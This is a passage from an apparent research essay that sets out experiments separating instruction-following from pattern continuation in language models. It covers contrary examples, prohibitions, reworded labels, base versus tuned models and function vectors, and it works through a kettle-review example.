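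To test the theory, researchers gave Qwen3-235B between 1 and 50 solved additions with the wrong symbol in place of +. When the symbol was always ×, the probabilities of the correct digits stabilized as the number of examples grew. When the symbol varied at random among ×, / and −, the probabilities kept fluctuating even after many examples. This matches the theory, but the evidence is weak because the main comparison used a single sum.

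The multiplication sign is also familiar. It normally means multiply, but the examples show addition, so the experiment is another conflict test. Tong and colleagues count following the examples as correct, whereas Camassa and Shiller would have counted it as a failure.

### Naming what to avoid

A prompt for a review could include the instruction "Don't write like a careless buyer". If the words "careless buyer" mainly act as a cue, adding the instruction should make the review more careless. If the model follows the instruction, the review should become less careless or stay the same.

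The test needs a comparison with the same prompt minus the prohibition, because a tuned model will usually avoid the forbidden style anyway. Suppose that without the prohibition, 2% of a model's reviews blame the kettle for the courier's mistakes. If the prohibition raises this to 6%, mentioning the fault has prompted the model to produce it, even though 94% of the reviews still avoid it. Avoiding the style may not show that the model followed the instruction either. In ordinary text, whatever follows "don't do this" is usually something else, so a model that only predicts text should often avoid the forbidden style too.

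There is little direct evidence on prompts that prohibit a style. Farajidizaji and Raina tested an instruction that tells the model to work out the correct option and then says "Do not select that option", but they averaged its results with those of two other wordings. A prohibition also has to overcome the effect of mentioning what it forbids. Goworek and Dubossarsky found that merely mentioning a word in a redefinition made it somewhat more likely, even in sentences where the redefinition gave no reason to use it.

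Quoting a careless review and marking it as one to avoid is a stronger version of the same test, since the model sees the style as well as its name. The closest evidence comes from a variation on Camassa and Shiller's "USA" instruction. They told the model that they would force some of its answers to be "EU" and that it should return to "USA" when the forcing stopped. Five of six models then complied more often. Compliance rose from 14% to 54% for Gemma-3 12B and from 8% to 35% for Gemma-3 27B, so labeling bad examples can make a model much more likely to follow the instruction.

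Llama 3.3, however, fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute the drop to noise, because they ran only 15 trials at each length. But each figure averages several lengths, so chance would rarely produce a drop this large. Naming the unwanted answer in the warning might have made the model more likely to give it, though this wouldn't explain why the other models improved.

If the prompt includes a kettle review marked as bad and the new review repeats its remark about a loose lid, the model may have taken the remark as a fact about the kettle, not as part of the style. Using a careless review of a different product, such as a toaster, solves this. The tester should also run the same example with the label "Write like this" to confirm that the model can pick up the style from one review.

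### Rewording the label

A model that responds to what a label means should write similar reviews whether the prompt says "an appliance engineer" or "someone who designs small appliances for a living". If it instead responds to the kinds of text where the words usually appear, the second label should work less well, because few reviews describe their writers that way.

Farajidizaji and Raina used three wordings for each instruction and found that wording mattered most in the models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. On financial news, where all three wordings asked for the opposite sentiment, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the wordings. With only three values, a spread that wide means one wording nearly always worked and another nearly always failed.

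Two wordings of an instruction rarely mean exactly the same thing. Goworek and Dubossarsky repeated their experiment with four rewordings on 56 pairs of words and found both reversals each time. One version applied the redefinition "for the next sentence only" and another "for the rest of this conversation". Adding a sentence that agreed with the redefinition made the substitute word about 15 points more likely under the "rest of this conversation" version, but 10 to 14 points less likely under the "next sentence only" version. A reader following the instructions would do roughly the same, because the "next sentence only" redefinition has expired by the time the model completes the final sentence. A difference between two wordings is therefore evidence against instruction-following only if both ask for the same thing.

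### Base and tuned versions

Giving the same prompt to a base model and its tuned version shows what tuning added. If the base model already writes an engineer's review when the prompt mentions an engineer, the same behavior in the tuned model is weak evidence that it is following an instruction. If only the tuned model does this, tuning caused the difference, although it may only have made text that follows instructions more likely.

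A web forum post describes a comparison in which its author told Pythia-160m, a tiny base model, to recommend one software design and also gave it a description of a different one. The model recommended the described design in 12 of 18 cases. It made no difference whether the instruction said that the model "MUST" use the other design or merely called it relevant. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, followed the strongest instruction in 5 of 6 cases where the two designs were similar, but in none of 6 where they were unrelated. These numbers are too small to establish much, and the two models differ in size and family as well as in tuning.

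Camassa and Shiller compared three stages of tuning in OLMo 3.1 32B, but didn't test a base model. After supervised tuning alone, the model complied with fixed-phrase instructions 43% of the time after one contrary reply and never after three or more. Adding preference optimisation raised compliance after one contrary reply to 85%. A final stage of reinforcement learning had no measurable effect. By 16 contrary replies, compliance had fallen to zero at every stage.

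We would expect this result if preference optimisation had only changed the prior, since the curve moved sideways and ended at the same level. The two Llama models are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 began to decline at around 30 contrary replies and reached 49% at 50, while Llama 3.3 was still at 95%. Llama 3.3's curve may have levelled off permanently, or it may drop after 100 replies. Only longer conversations could distinguish a deeper change from a larger sideways shift.

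Prompt format also complicates the comparison of base and tuned models. Tuned models are trained on a chat format with special markers around each message, which rarely appear in a base model's training data. Using the markers puts the base model at a disadvantage, and leaving them out does the same to the tuned model, so it is best to test each model with and without them.

### Instructions and examples inside the model

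All these tests infer a cause from the output. Researchers can also look for it in the model's activations. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, asked whether "Map a country to its capital city" and a list of countries with their capitals put a model into the same internal state. They used function vectors, which an earlier team had developed for examples:

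1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and record the average output of each attention head.
2. Run it on similar prompts that reveal nothing about the task, such as examples with shuffled answers or an instruction replaced by unrelated text.
3. During these uninformative runs, insert each head's recorded output in turn and measure how much it raises the probability of the right answer.
4. Take the 20 heads that help most and add up their average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector.

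Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without instructions or examples. Davidson and colleagues showed that this also works with vectors taken from instructions. In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

Instructions and examples mostly involved different attention heads. Of the top 20 heads for each, 7 were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Even 4 is well above chance, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 1,024 heads and two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. Using the instruction and example vectors together usually worked better than using either alone, although for some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well.

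Tuning mattered much more for instructions than for examples. Function vectors from examples worked in both base and tuned models, while those from instructions were considerably weaker in base models. In OLMo 2, the instruction vectors improved with supervised tuning and again with preference optimisation, but hardly at all with the final reinforcement learning. Compliance showed a similar pattern in Camassa and Shiller's test of a later OLMo. Davidson and colleagues suggest that tuning adds a second way of working out the task and leaves the older one largely unchanged.

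These results count against the simplest version of the pattern account, in which an instruction is another kind of example. They don't settle the question, because a model that inferred a type of text from both instructions and examples would still need different heads to read a sentence and to compare a list of pairs. The activations of the shared heads also became more similar in later layers, as they would if two sources of evidence led to one conclusion. The tasks were simple, with very short answers, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The method also can't rule out a common representation that it failed to find. Nobody has compared the function vectors from a description of a style with those from examples of it.

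### One request through all the tests

A tester first compares the request "Review this kettle as an appliance engineer would" with a plain "Review this kettle." She runs each version on 50 products and counts spelling mistakes, complaints about delivery, and technical details such as wattage and boiling time. If the reviews are equally technical, mentioning the engineer didn't make them more technical, and there is no effect to explain.

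| Test | Change to the prompt | If the model follows the request | If it continues a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Add 1 to 25 careless reviews | Stays technical | Becomes careless as they accumulate |
| Invented style | Ask for the seven-word rules instead | Keeps the rules | Writes an ordinary review |
| Prohibition | Add "Don't write like a careless buyer" | No more careless | Slightly more careless |
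| Marked example | Add a careless toaster review under "Not like this" | No more careless | More careless |
| Reworded label | "as someone who designs small appliances for a living would" | Equally technical | Less technical |
| Base version | Give the same text to the base model | Only the tuned model complies | Both respond in much the same way |

We can apply the earlier made-up numbers to the conflict test. If the starting odds of a careless review are 1 to 1,000, one careless example multiplies them by ten, and the discount is α = 0.5, then the odds after N examples are 10^√N to 1,000.

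| Careless examples | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless reviews, if the model continues a pattern | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

A model that followed the request would stay near zero throughout. With four examples, the two accounts' predictions differ by only 9 points, or four or five reviews out of 50, so a tester who stopped there could easily mistake one for the other.

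Real results will probably be mixed. Suppose a model follows the seven-word rules and writes equally technical reviews under both labels, but the prohibition raises complaints about the courier from 2% to 6%, and 16 careless examples make most of its reviews careless. The first two results would show that the model can act on a description without a matching type of text. The other two would show that the wording and examples affect it in ways the user didn't ask for.

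Two more runs would help explain why the model followed the 16 examples instead of the request. In one, the tester moves the request to the end of the prompt. If the reviews become technical again, the request was mainly too far from the end before. In the other, she leaves the request at the start and adds that the pasted reviews came from other customers, whose style she doesn't want. If this restores the engineer's style, the model probably took the examples as a sign of what she wanted. If the reviews stay careless in both runs, pattern imitation is the most likely explanation.
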